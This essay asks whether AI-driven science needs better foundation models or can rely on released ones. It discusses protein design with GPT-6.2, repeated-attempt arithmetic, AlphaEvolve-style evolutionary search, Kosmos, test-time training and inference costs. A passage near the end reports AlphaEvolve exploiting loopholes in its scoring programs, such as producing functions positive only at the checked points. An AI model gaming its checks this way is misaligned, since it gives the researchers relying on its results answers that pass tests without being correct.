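# Does AI-Driven Scientific Discovery Need Better Foundation Models, or Do Existing Ones Suffice?

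## What does it mean to say that existing models suffice?

Scientists now use artificial intelligence in nearly every part of research, from reading the literature to choosing the next experiment, and they mostly use two kinds of model. A *foundation model* is a large model trained on broad data and used for many tasks. Familiar examples are general language models such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A *specialised scientific model* makes one kind of prediction, such as the shape of a protein, the forces between atoms or next week's weather. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, catalogued more than 2,600 specialised models and found that the two kinds complement each other. Scientists use language models for general analysis, coding and drafting papers, and specialised models for predictions and data within a field.

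General models have improved quickly, and people are getting striking results with them. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes ten days in November 2026 in which AI systems helped produce several results, including a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the prime numbers. People still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. It is unclear how much such results depend on the newest models. Older models might have produced them with more effort, and currently available models might be able to advance science a long way even if no better one ever appeared. Whether existing models suffice depends heavily on what "existing" and "suffice" mean.

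### One project, from question to tested result

A protein-design project that OpenAI published on 24 November 2026 contains all the parts that matter. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports an attempt to have a general language model design proteins using only reasoning and code. In the main experiment, the model had to design very small proteins that would bind to a chosen site on a larger one. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) lists the five targets, all human proteins: PD-L1, IL-7Rα, TrkA, VEGF-A and IL-17A.

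The foundation model was GPT-6.2. Like any foundation model, it consists mostly of *weights*, the many numbers that training adjusts and ordinary use does not change. A language model on its own only turns text into more text, so it needs a *scaffold*, the software that gives it instructions, memory, tools and a loop to work in. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the scaffold formats a prompt, passes the model's requests to the right tools, adds the results to the conversation, and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. An *agent* is a model and its scaffold, with a goal and the means to act on it.

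*OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that for the target IL-7Rα, the model first proposed ways the two proteins might interact. It then wrote and ran code to explore which shapes and amino acids would support that interaction. Every pass through such a loop uses *inference compute*, the computing power needed to run a model rather than train it. More inference compute allows more attempts, or longer reasoning on each, with the same weights.

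Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences for GPT-6.2's shapes and picked which candidates were worth making. So a general model produced the shapes, a job that specialised software used to do, but the process still relied on specialised software for these later steps.

Picking designs also involves the last important part, the *verifier*, which is anything that checks whether a proposed answer is right. Screening software is a cheap verifier but can be wrong, so the results that count come from laboratory tests, which are slow and expensive. Onava, a protein company, made 322 of the designs and found evidence of binding in 35, a *hit rate* of 10.9%. *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), from the Japanese site oaoage, breaks the hits down by target: 18 for IL-17A, eight for VEGF-A, five for PD-L1, three for IL-7Rα and one for TrkA. These results are only early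 *validation*, because a protein that binds its target may also bind the wrong things, fall apart, do nothing useful in a cell or harm the patient, and each of those possibilities needs its own tests.

RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) suggested that pure mathematics might be the easiest place for AI to make discoveries, because a computer can check a formally written theorem from end to end. An agent working in mathematics can therefore find out whether it has succeeded as it works, while one working in biology has to wait for a person or robot to make the protein.

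### Freezing the model

Suppose that no better general model ever came out. In *To what extents will currently-shaped AI speed up biology research?*, TsviBT (2026) imagines a version of this for biology, in which AI capabilities level off because of strong regulation or a technological plateau. The *fixed-model condition* is a stricter version that freezes only the weights of already released general models. Scaffolds, tools, specialised models, verifiers, datasets, laboratories and users' skill may all improve, and spending may rise without limit.

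In the protein project, OpenAI could not replace GPT-6.2 with a stronger successor under this condition, but it could run the same model on a thousand times as many designs, give it better screening software, have Onava test 30,000 proteins instead of 322, or put the results of one round into the prompt for the next. The *capability overhang* is whatever such efforts would add to what people get from existing models today.

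TsviBT's category, "current-shape AI", is much broader. It includes systems like today's but more knowledgeable, faster, more reliable and able to hold more context, and excludes only significantly new architectures and methods. It might include several ordinary generations of GPT or Claude. An optimistic answer to TsviBT's question is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the frozen models would do as well.

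The restriction to released models also matters. In OpenAI's tests, an internal research model that outsiders could not use did best on most tasks. On MotifBench, a computational benchmark for designing proteins around a prescribed structural piece, 43.7% of the internal model's designs succeeded, against 27.8% for the specialised model RFdiffusion; GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. Antoine Tilloy, a theoretical physicist outside these companies, judges in *The short age of dragon riders* (2026) that the internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic are a generation ahead of what the public has. So a discovery made with an unreleased model is weak evidence of what existing models, in the sense of the condition, can do.

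It is hard to say whether an existing model that has been trained further still counts as an existing model or is now a better one. OpenAI built GPT-4b micro, for example, for work with the biotechnology company Retro Biosciences. According to a passage from the announcement quoted in the discussion thread *Accelerating life sciences research*, OpenAI started from a scaled-down GPT-4o, to use what it already knew, and then trained it further. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes the new training material as protein data enriched with evolutionary and functional context.

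There is a reasonable case for either answer. The general model did not improve; the result was a tool for one field, and the fixed-model condition allows tools to improve. But the weights changed, which is ordinarily what "a better model" means. The permissive reading also sets no clear limit on further training. Tilloy notes that models can now improve by solving new tasks with checkable answers, so a developer who kept adding scientific tasks of that kind might end up with a stronger general reasoner, even though each addition counted only as improving a tool.

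Whether a model still counts as an existing one after further training seems to depend best on the purpose of that training. Training a copy of an old model to predict proteins makes a specialised scientific model, which the condition can allow if this is stated. But training it to reason better about everything amounts to building the next foundation model. Some cases will fall in between, and anyone estimating how far frozen models can go should state how they classify them.

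### Three claims in one word

"Existing models suffice" can mean at least three things:

1. Existing models can produce some discoveries.
2. Existing models can keep raising the rate of discovery for years.
3. Existing models can do everything that better models would.

Let *E(t)* be the set of discoveries that people could reach by year *t* with the frozen models, and *B(t)* the set they could reach if better models kept arriving. Old models remain available when new ones appear, so *E(t)* is a subset of *B(t)*. The modest claim is that *E(t)* is not empty. The claim about the rate is that *E(t)* grows by more each year than the year before. The claim of parity is that *E(t)* and *B(t)* are the same set. The modest claim can be true while parity is false, because *E(t)* can contain some discoveries without containing everything in *B(t)*.

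The evidence from late 2026 looks roughly like that. The modest claim is safe, at least for technical results. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) reported new laboratory work with a model that OpenAI has since replaced, and the 35 binders from GPT-6.2 also support the claim. This evidence won't satisfy someone who reserves the word "discovery" for new concepts. RAND's commentary made that distinction in June 2025, separating computational feats such as the protein-structure model AlphaFold from ideas like natural selection, and its author knew of no conceptual discovery by a language model. The models have changed a great deal since then. Tilloy, writing in November 2026, finds the public ones stronger than most theoretical physicists at most technical tasks, but still worse than the best researchers at posing good questions.

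Parity looks false on the same protein tasks. When ranking mutations by their effect on a protein's stability, GPT-5.6 scored 0.41 and GPT-6.2, then unreleased, scored 0.57. OpenAI's internal research model did best on most of the tests. These are computational scores, and OpenAI warns that memorised material may have affected some of the benchmarks. Still, successive models have kept doing better, and it would be an odd coincidence if the improvement stopped exactly at the one now on sale.

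A better score does not always make a new discovery possible, however. At a hit rate of 10.9%, a laboratory has to test about nine designs for each binder it finds. At 19%, the rate that 凤凰网 cites from RFdiffusion's original paper, it would need to test about five. The comparison is rough because the two experiments were separate. Where tests are cheap, a laboratory with the weaker model can buy more of them and end up with the same protein. This is riskier for a target like TrkA, which had only one hit in the whole campaign. A slightly worse model might well have found none, and nobody would have known how many more tests to pay for.

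The three claims don't form a sequence in which each implies the one before. Suppose that every idea in a field must wait five years for an experiment and the queue is already full. Better models would add nothing there, so parity would hold, but the claim about a rising rate would be false because the rate of discovery would stay flat. Several of the people who disagree about AI and science are disagreeing about how much of science resembles that field.

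"Prerequisite" is ambiguous in the same ways. Calling better models a prerequisite for discovery may mean that nothing gets discovered without them, which the binders disprove. It may mean that discovery would stop speeding up without them. Or it may mean that some discoveries are beyond the reach of existing models, which is a much weaker claim and probably true. Someone can consistently believe that better models are a prerequisite in this last sense and that existing models suffice for a great deal.

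### Who thinks what

Noah Smith, who writes the economics newsletter Noahpinion, makes the boldest case for existing models. In *Superintelligence is already here, today* (2026), he points out that computers had superhuman memory and speed before language models existed. In the 1970s, for example, mathematicians used one to prove the four-colour theorem by checking a very large number of cases. But computers lacked language, concepts and the ability to see patterns in loosely structured knowledge. Language models supply these at roughly human level, and Smith thinks that is enough. In his view, a system that reasons like a fairly smart person, but reads a whole scientific literature in minutes and never tires, can do mental work that no person can.

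It follows that the reasoning need not improve for science to gain a lot. Smith's favourite illustration is the collection of more than a thousand problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. AI tools had helped to move about 100 of them into the solved column within months, mostly by finding results already in the literature, and in at least two cases by constructing an original proof with little human input. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Smith quotes, describes the method as taking 20 techniques and trying them all on 1,000 problems. Smith also cites an experiment that connected GPT-5 to an *automated laboratory*, where robots carry out experiments that software chooses, and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. (He credits Google; GPT-5 is OpenAI's model.)

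His later essays emphasize the number of AI agents more than their intelligence. Smith (2026), in *A golden age of science is coming*, argues that the supply of researchers is no longer limited, since anyone with chips and data centres can run more agents on more questions. In another Noahpinion essay from 2026, he takes seriously the idea that intelligence has diminishing returns, which would reduce the advantage of better models over existing ones, but he still expects large gains. Factories could record the many small tricks their workers know and have AI improve on them, and AI might find regularities in nature too complicated for any person to state.

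I̶f this is right, the claim about a rising rate has a decent chance of being true.

Smith says his argument applies if an agent can function as an autonomous researcher, and that condition is its weak point. An agent with no taste in problems could still work through the list of questions Erdős left, but most fields have no such list. If Tilloy is right about research taste, people would still have to tell a million copies of a public model which questions are worth asking. Smith concedes that it is "not clear yet" whether AI has sped science up, and he expects better models to do more than existing ones.

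Periodic Labs, a startup that builds automated laboratories for physics and materials research, sees a shortage of experimental testing rather than of intelligence. The company wrote in its launch statement, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), that "Intelligence is necessary, but not sufficient," because an idea becomes knowledge only when it agrees with reality. Its co-founder Ekin Dogus Cubuk likewise says in Physics Today's *Ekin Dogus Cubuk runs a startup to accelerate physics R&D using AI* that theory and simulations are not enough in solid-state physics. But this position does not clearly support the view that frozen models suffice. Maginative's *Periodic Labs launches with $300M to build an "AI scientist"* presents the company's experiments as a source of new data now that model training has used up the internet's text, and training on that data would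 fall under the disputed case.

Ríos-García and colleagues argue that the base model has to change. They tested agents built on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS, all from 2024 or 2025, and concluded that better scaffolds alone would not fix how these agents handle evidence. Of all the positions, theirs is the most opposed to the fixed-model condition, which holds constant the part they want to improve, though their evidence predates GPT-6.

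In *Could AI slow science?*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology in July 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor blame the institutions of science. They argue that scientists already produce more papers than they can absorb, and that AI will increase the number of papers faster than it increases understanding. On this view, a better model could make matters worse unless journals, universities and funders change what they reward.

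A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the essay sets out to answer AI leaders who predict cures for cancer and a century of progress in a decade, but those leaders have in mind future AI very different from the language models of July 2025. That is a fair criticism of the essay's framing. It has less force against the fixed-model condition, which is about the limits of existing models, though those are now the models of late 2026. Some of the essay's argument also applies to newer models. If the bottleneck is scientists' attention, a model that is better at writing papers does not give them more of it, but a model that could reliably check other people's work might. Smith also quotes a claim by Narayanan and Kapoor that applies to future systems, which is that in many areas, such as forecasting elections, chance limits accuracy and trained people are already close to that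 limit.

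## How much more can be got out of a model that never changes?

A language model's output is partly random, so the same frozen model can fail on a problem in one attempt and solve it in another. The simplest way to get more out of it is to ask again. Researchers also use software to steer the attempts towards better answers, connect the model to simulators, keep records of earlier findings for it to read, and train a copy on the one problem they care about. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from mathematics and computing, and from models that were a generation or more old by late 2026.

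### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose a model solves a certain problem with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, meaning that a failure on one does not change the odds on the next. All *k* attempts fail with probability *(1 − p)^k*, so at least one succeeds with probability *1 − (1 − p)^k*. A model with *p* = 0.001 will almost certainly fail if it is tried only once or twice, but its chance of succeeding at least once is 63% over 1,000 attempts and more than 99% over 5,000.

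When the success rate per attempt, *p*, is small, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts depends almost entirely on the product of *p* and *k*. A model with half the success rate therefore needs about twice as many attempts to have the same chance. If each attempt costs a tenth as much, the total cost is about a fifth of the stronger model's.

Somebody still has to find the right answer among the 1,000 attempts. On average, one attempt is right and 999 are wrong. A verifier that accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones would accept the right answer along with about ten wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted answers would be right. If *f* is the share of wrong answers accepted, the share of accepted answers that are right is *p / (p + f(1 − p))*, which does not depend on the number of attempts, *k*. With a million attempts, the verifier would accept about 1,000 right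 answers and about 10,000 wrong ones.

Raising *p* tenfold, which might take a much better model, lifts the 9% to about 50%. Adding a second check that also lets through 1% of wrong answers, but errs independently of the first, lifts it to about 91%. So better checking can help more than a better model. A mathematician with a proof checker has an *f* of practically zero, but a biologist who screens candidates by computer has a higher *f* and may have to test all eleven in the laboratory to find the one that works.

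### Search guided by a score

Independent attempts throw away whatever the failures got right. If the verifier returns a score instead of a yes or no, software can keep the better failures and have the model improve them. The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve*, it evolves computer programs in a loop:

1. A person writes an evaluation program, which scores any candidate, and supplies a starting program, which can be very crude.
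2. The software picks a parent program from a database, adds a few others as inspiration, and puts them all into a prompt along with their scores.
3. A language model proposes changes to the parent's code.
4. The software makes the changes, runs the new program and scores it. Easy tests can come first, so that bad programs never reach the expensive ones.
5. The new program goes into the database with its score, and the loop returns to step 2.

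The database favours high-scoring programs but also preserves variety, so the search does not fill up with near-copies of one idea. The models' weights stay frozen throughout. AlphaEvolve ran on two models: Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and could generate many candidates, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which was slower but occasionally produced a much better one.

Novikov and colleagues tested the system on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method since 1969 had needed 49. At Google, it sped up an operation used in training Gemini by 23% on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

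AlphaEvolve often evolves a program that searches for the answer. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used it this way on many of the 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far, and could try millions of candidates in that time. One slow, expensive call to the language model therefore led to a large amount of cheap computation, which suits anyone with a frozen model and plenty of ordinary computers.

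When Novikov and colleagues replaced AlphaEvolve's pair of Gemini models with a single small one on the matrix problem, the results got significantly worse for the same computing budget. Results also got worse when they kept the models but removed the evolution, giving the models the same starting program every time.

Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong model with one that cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. On an autocorrelation inequality, which asks how flat a certain combination of a function with itself can be, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls. Running it many times was still the most economical way to beat the best published bound, at a total cost of a few dollars. But on a harder problem about Nikodym sets, which are certain sets of points in finite spaces, the cheap model never reached the most elaborate constructions.

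The inequality fits the arithmetic above, with *p* halved and a much lower price. In the Nikodym problem, *p* seems to have dropped almost to zero. Georgiev and colleagues also found that runs with only the strong model sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in the cheaper, weaker one. They suspect that the weaker model's ideas, though worse on average, added variety.

*LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) builds a system on this trade. It uses a small open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, for about 90% of its edits and a larger one, Gemini 3.0 Flash, mainly to propose programs unlike any it has already stored. On seven problems from computer-systems research, such as scheduling database transactions, LEVI was compared with published runs that used GPT-5 or Gemini 3.0 Pro, and it got the best score on six. It cost $4.50 on most problems and $12.50 on one, while the published runs cost $15 to $30. Both the models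 and the search software differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either, but it shows that a cheaper model can get better results if the software is good enough. *CodeEvolve* (2025), another open system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks, and did well for its cost with open models.

Still, a better model usually helps a good search too. *CoEvoP&R* (2026) applies this kind of search to chip design, placing components so that the wires between them are short and signals arrive on time. Separate attempts with no evolution scored 2.14, while evolution guided by scores alone reached 3.42. The evolution runs used the same number of full evaluations but took nearly twice the computing time. Stronger models raised the scores further under the same prompts and budgets.

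The search may not need to be elaborate, however. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested three methods on nine mathematical problems, giving each method $20 per problem. One was ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, which used a mix of stronger and cheaper Gemini 2.5 models. The other two used only the strongest of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Plain independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems. A slightly more complex method, which showed the model a random selection of its earlier programs that had run successfully, did so on six. The researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so luck may have affected some of these comparisons.

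Changing the problem helped more. On one of the nine problems, the uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve had improved the best bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods got stuck there. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions. With the same models and budget, all three methods reached 0.3482, a gain about twenty times as large as AlphaEvolve's. But people reformulated the problem, and none of these systems does this itself.

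Old models may also differ in how well they search, in ways that their test scores don't show. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, put 15 models into the same evolutionary loop on eight small tasks, such as finding a short route through 60 cities. The models were mostly from 2023 to 2025 and ranged from a tiny Llama to GPT-4o. A model's ability to solve a task without any search predicted its final result fairly well, but models that started with similar ability often finished with very different results. How often a run produced small improvements explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as that initial ability did. DeepSeek-V3 did best in the first round but didn't improve the most afterwards. It would therefore help to test a frozen model in the loop before choosing it for a long search.

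### Tools, memory and written advice

All of this requires a way to compute the score. Where the real system is too slow or valuable to experiment on, a simulator can take its place. To find a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, AlphaEvolve tested candidates on a simulator that replayed past workloads. After Google adopted the winning rule, measurements confirmed that it recovered 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. That check mattered because a search can exploit any difference between a simulator and the real system. Novikov and colleagues leave out problems that require experiments by hand, which excludes a large part of science.

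Other AI systems can serve as tools too. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to find a construction for a problem about Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. A second system, Deep Think, proved that the construction worked, and a third, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that a computer could check. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it themselves. A frozen general model can also improve specialised scientific models. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve improved DeepConsensus, a model that corrects errors in DNA sequencing, which cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%.

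Long projects are a different problem, because a model works from the text in its prompt and agents tend to lose coherence after too many steps. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) tries to solve this with a shared store of findings, called a world model. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a research goal. In each cycle, it runs up to ten tasks in parallel, some analysing the data and others searching the literature. It adds a summary of each result to the world model, then uses the world model to choose the next cycle's tasks. An early finding can therefore prompt an analysis many hours later, even though no single agent worked on both.

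In one test, Kosmos received measurements of brain chemistry from mice whose bodies had been cooled, and had to explain why the cooling protected their brains. Its analysis pointed to nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It searched the literature, found that cells under such conditions often save energy by recycling nucleotides, and then tested whether the cells might have been making new ones instead. It reached the same conclusion as an unpublished human analysis of the same data. But Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data covered only one moment, so Kosmos could not really rule out that the cells were making new nucleotides.

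In an average run, Kosmos read about 1,500 papers and executed 42,000 lines of code. The scientists who worked with it judged that the number of valuable findings grew in proportion to the number of cycles, up to 20, the most tested. This is some of the best evidence that longer runs help outside mathematics, though it relies on the estimates of a few collaborating groups.

Outside experts also checked 102 statements from three of the reports and found 79.4% of them accurate. Accuracy was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis, 82.1% for statements from the literature, and only 57.9% for interpretations that combined the two. The last figure is rough, since the percentages are consistent with 11 correct interpretations out of 19. A good memory should help most with these interpretations, and Kosmos has no automatic verifier for them. Longer runs would produce more interpretations, but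 not necessarily a larger share of correct ones.

People can also write advice for a model to read before it starts. Developers often package such advice as "skills", which are files of instructions for a certain kind of work. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve on a problem about packing circles into a square. It matched the best earlier result in all three runs with a prompt full of expert hints, but in only one of three with a bare description of the problem. AlphaEvolve can write some of its own advice. The model suggests instructions, and the system keeps those that lead to good programs. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did worse without this feature.

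Very little advice is sometimes enough to improve a model's results. In one of the Nikodym experiments, AlphaEvolve kept producing sets larger than the smallest known ones. Georgiev and colleagues then told it what size was possible, but not how to reach it. It immediately started finding better sets and eventually matched the known size. Nobody can give that hint when the best answer is unknown, though a mathematician's good guess might provide some of the same benefit.

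Users also learn. Georgiev and colleagues say that they got better at prompting AlphaEvolve with practice, and that experts on a problem always got better results from it than non-experts. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scores would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Much of what users learn is specific to the system they are using. A frozen model might therefore be easier to use well in one respect, because people's knowledge of its quirks would not go out of date.

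### Training a copy on a single problem

All these methods leave the model unchanged from the first attempt to the last. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) instead trained the model on its own attempts. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, one problem at a time. In each of 50 rounds, the model made 512 attempts, a program scored them, and training adjusted a small set of added weights to make the best kinds of attempt more likely. A run cost about $500, or roughly two cents an attempt.

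Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, but a discovery needs only one excellent answer, however bad the rest are. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore maximise *log E[exp(βR)]*, where *R* is the reward, *E* is the average over attempts and *β* controls how strongly the training favours the highest rewards. With *β* = 5, an attempt with a reward of 1 counts about 148 times as much as one with a reward of 0. If *β* is too high early on, the training becomes unstable, and if it is too low later, small improvements have little effect, so the software adjusts it during the run. Each round also starts from promising earlier solutions, with a bonus for those the model has seldom tried to improve.

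For comparison, they had the unchanged model make the same number of separate attempts, 25,600.

| Problem | Best human result | Best earlier AI result | 25,600 separate attempts | 25,600 attempts with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
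| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul program on an H100 chip, in microseconds (lower is better) | 1,371 | none | 5,390 | 1,161 |

The minimum overlap problem is to split the whole numbers from 1 to 2*n* into two equal groups so that no single difference between members of the two groups comes up too often. TriMul is an operation inside AlphaFold, and the human result comes from a competition to write the fastest program for it. The trained model also beat the best human score in a past programming contest, by 567,062 points to 566,997, and raised the score of a method for removing noise from single-cell measurements from 0.64 to 0.71.

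The trained model did not beat the record on the second autocorrelation problem, and in another chip-programming competition it was no better than the best human entry. The researchers had trained it on a different kind of chip from the one used in that competition. Where it did set mathematical records, the gains were tiny. On the minimum overlap problem, it improved on AlphaEvolve by about one part in 8,000. Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that even small gains on such problems matter, because they can rule out whole families of approaches.

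The fixed-model condition can allow the altered copy, because by the test of purpose it is a disposable specialised tool that serves one problem and isn't needed once the run is over. Even if all training is forbidden, the column of separate attempts still contains one result better than any earlier human or AI record, the 0.380906 on minimum overlap, which a modest model reached through repeated attempts alone.

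The starting model matters even with training. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also applied the same method to the mathematical problems with the much smaller Qwen3-8B. It reached 0.380932 on minimum overlap, slightly worse than the human record, and did worse than gpt-oss-120b on both inequalities.

### When repetition can replace a better model

On minimum overlap, 25,600 separate attempts were enough to set a record. On TriMul, the best program from the same number of attempts was nearly four times slower than the best human one, and slower than the fifth-placed human entry. If the attempts were independent, no successes in 25,600 would imply, with 95% confidence, that the chance of success per attempt, *p*, was below about 1 in 8,500. The failures alone can't show whether *p* was 1 in 10,000, in which case a few hundred dollars more might have been enough, or 1 in a trillion. Training succeeded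 by raising *p*, which repeated attempts leave unchanged.

Repeated attempts may also keep failing on the same problems. Suppose two models each succeed on one attempt in 1,000, on average, across 1,000 problems, so they have the same expected score on a benchmark that allows one attempt per problem. If the first has a 0.001 chance of success on every attempt at every problem, 1,000 attempts at each should solve about 632 of them. The second always solves one problem and never solves the others, so 1,000 attempts at each will still solve only one.

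Something like this seems to have happened with the kissing number in 11 dimensions, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. The record was 592 until AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593. With $20 each, the three methods that Gideoni and colleagues tested reached only 402, 438 and 438. They explain that language models often try, at least at first, to build an arrangement from scratch instead of extending a known one. Spending more on attempts of that kind would probably have achieved little. AlphaEvolve had more guidance and probably a much larger budget. Different prompts, models or starting points can make attempts less alike, which is one reason Tanveer begins with a set of deliberately different programs, including some bad ones.

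A weak verifier does more damage in a guided search than the 9% example suggests, because the search keeps whatever scores well, including wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Georgiev and colleagues sometimes found AlphaEvolve exploiting loopholes. If the scoring program checked that a function was positive only at certain points, the search could find functions that were positive there and negative in between. Random noise in the scores causes similar trouble. Gideoni and colleagues studied systems that design scaffolds for competition mathematics and choose between them using a few noisy tests. The chosen scaffolds had mostly won by luck, and on new problems they all did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer.

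Repeated attempts can replace a better model when the existing one has some real chance of success, its attempts differ from one another, and a quick check can reliably recognise a right answer. Many optimisation problems in mathematics and computing meet all three conditions. Repetition is a poor substitute when the answer depends on an idea that the model never produces. Georgiev and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. AlphaEvolve did best on constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics but had not been found because finding the right combination of standard ideas took too much time and effort. They think it is probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new insight. Their experience was with models from 2025, and newer ones may be able to do much more. But whatever the limit now is for the best released model, extra attempts alone will not raise it much.

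### More users, and the price of another attempt

Existing models have a lot of unused capacity because many scientists have hardly started using them. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI found that 17% of biology preprints acknowledged using a language model (*Our latest work*). Some authors no doubt use one without saying so, and an acknowledgement may mean only that a model tidied up the English. Still, most biologists are probably not getting everything they can out of these systems. Starting can be quick, at least in mathematics, where Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem for AlphaEvolve.

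Wider use and longer searches both depend on price, which has been falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

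The same example shows why this trend would not hold if the model were fixed. The cost fell 725-fold because OpenAI released a newer model that could do the same job as o3, not because o3 itself became that much cheaper. Roodman and Bye measure the cheapest way of reaching a score at each date, so their trend includes every replacement of this kind.

Some of the fall in price would remain without new models, because compute is also getting cheaper. Roodman and Bye calculate that AI is getting cheaper six times faster than compute. If they are comparing exponential rates, as seems likely, the price of compute falls by a factor of about 1.5 a year. Over two years, cheaper compute alone would make a frozen model about 2.4 times cheaper to run, while the 13-fold annual trend would make a fixed score 169 times cheaper to reach.

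The price of running an unchanged model can also fall without better hardware, because companies can find more efficient ways to run the same weights and competition can reduce their profit margins. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall in price, of five to ten times a year, and attributes it to a mixture of economic forces, better hardware and more efficient algorithms. Its category of more efficient algorithms covers both new models and better ways of running old ones, so the split does not fully show how much of the fall would have happened without new models.

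Roodman and Bye also find that the price of a newly reached level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Even the slower rate includes the effect of new models. If models stopped changing, most of the 13-fold fall would therefore probably stop, and a frozen model might get two or three times cheaper each year. That is a guess, but a much higher number would be hard to defend on this evidence. The number would be higher if developers could train smaller copies that were as good as the frozen model but no better, but the condition also leaves unclear whether they could.

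This affects a dispute about the cost of running the newest models. Toby Ord, whose argument Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises, thinks much recent training has worked by teaching models to make good use of longer answers, so users have to pay for more inference compute every time. He estimates that it takes about 10,000 times more of this training to match what 100 times more inference can do. Epoch replies that the data are limited and that the cost of any given capability falls quickly. The second point would be much weaker if models stopped changing. But Ord's estimate, if roughly right, is good news for anyone who can't train a better model but can afford to run an existing one for longer.

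The number of attempts could keep growing even if the price fell slowly, because companies are still building data centres. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites an upper estimate of nearly two billion agents in the near future if they run on cheap models.

One reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that they had counted only the cost of the model's thinking. Useful work also needs retries, a scaffold, a verifier and a person who approves the result, and the reader expected those costs to fall much more slowly. In the earlier example, suppose each of the 1,000 attempts costs one cent and each of the eleven accepted answers needs a $1,000 laboratory test. The attempts cost $10 and the tests $11,000. Making the model 13 times cheaper would save about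 $9, while a screening program that let through half as many wrong answers would save about $5,000.

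## Does the model matter more than the software around it?

AlphaEvolve and Kosmos get better results from a frozen model by putting better software, called a scaffold, around it. But Ríos-García and colleagues found that the scaffold hardly mattered when they tested agents on scientific work. In their April 2026 analysis, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the scaffold for 1.5%. If that held for scientific agents in general, people who could not get a better model would gain little from better software.

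This result probably doesn't hold in general, because such shares depend on which models and scaffolds a study compares. This study compared three very different models in two very simple scaffolds.

### More than 25,000 runs

The tests covered eight domains. In four of them, the right steps are fairly well known and the agent mainly has to carry them out: simulating molecules, building a computer model of a molecule on a catalyst's surface, training a small program to predict a property of materials, and operating an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface with a fine tip. Three others require the agent to form and test hypotheses: working out a molecule's structure from its spectra, identifying the ions dissolved in a sample by adding reagents, and inferring a hidden circuit from resistance measurements. The eighth, planning how to make a molecule from chemicals that can be bought,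 falls in between.

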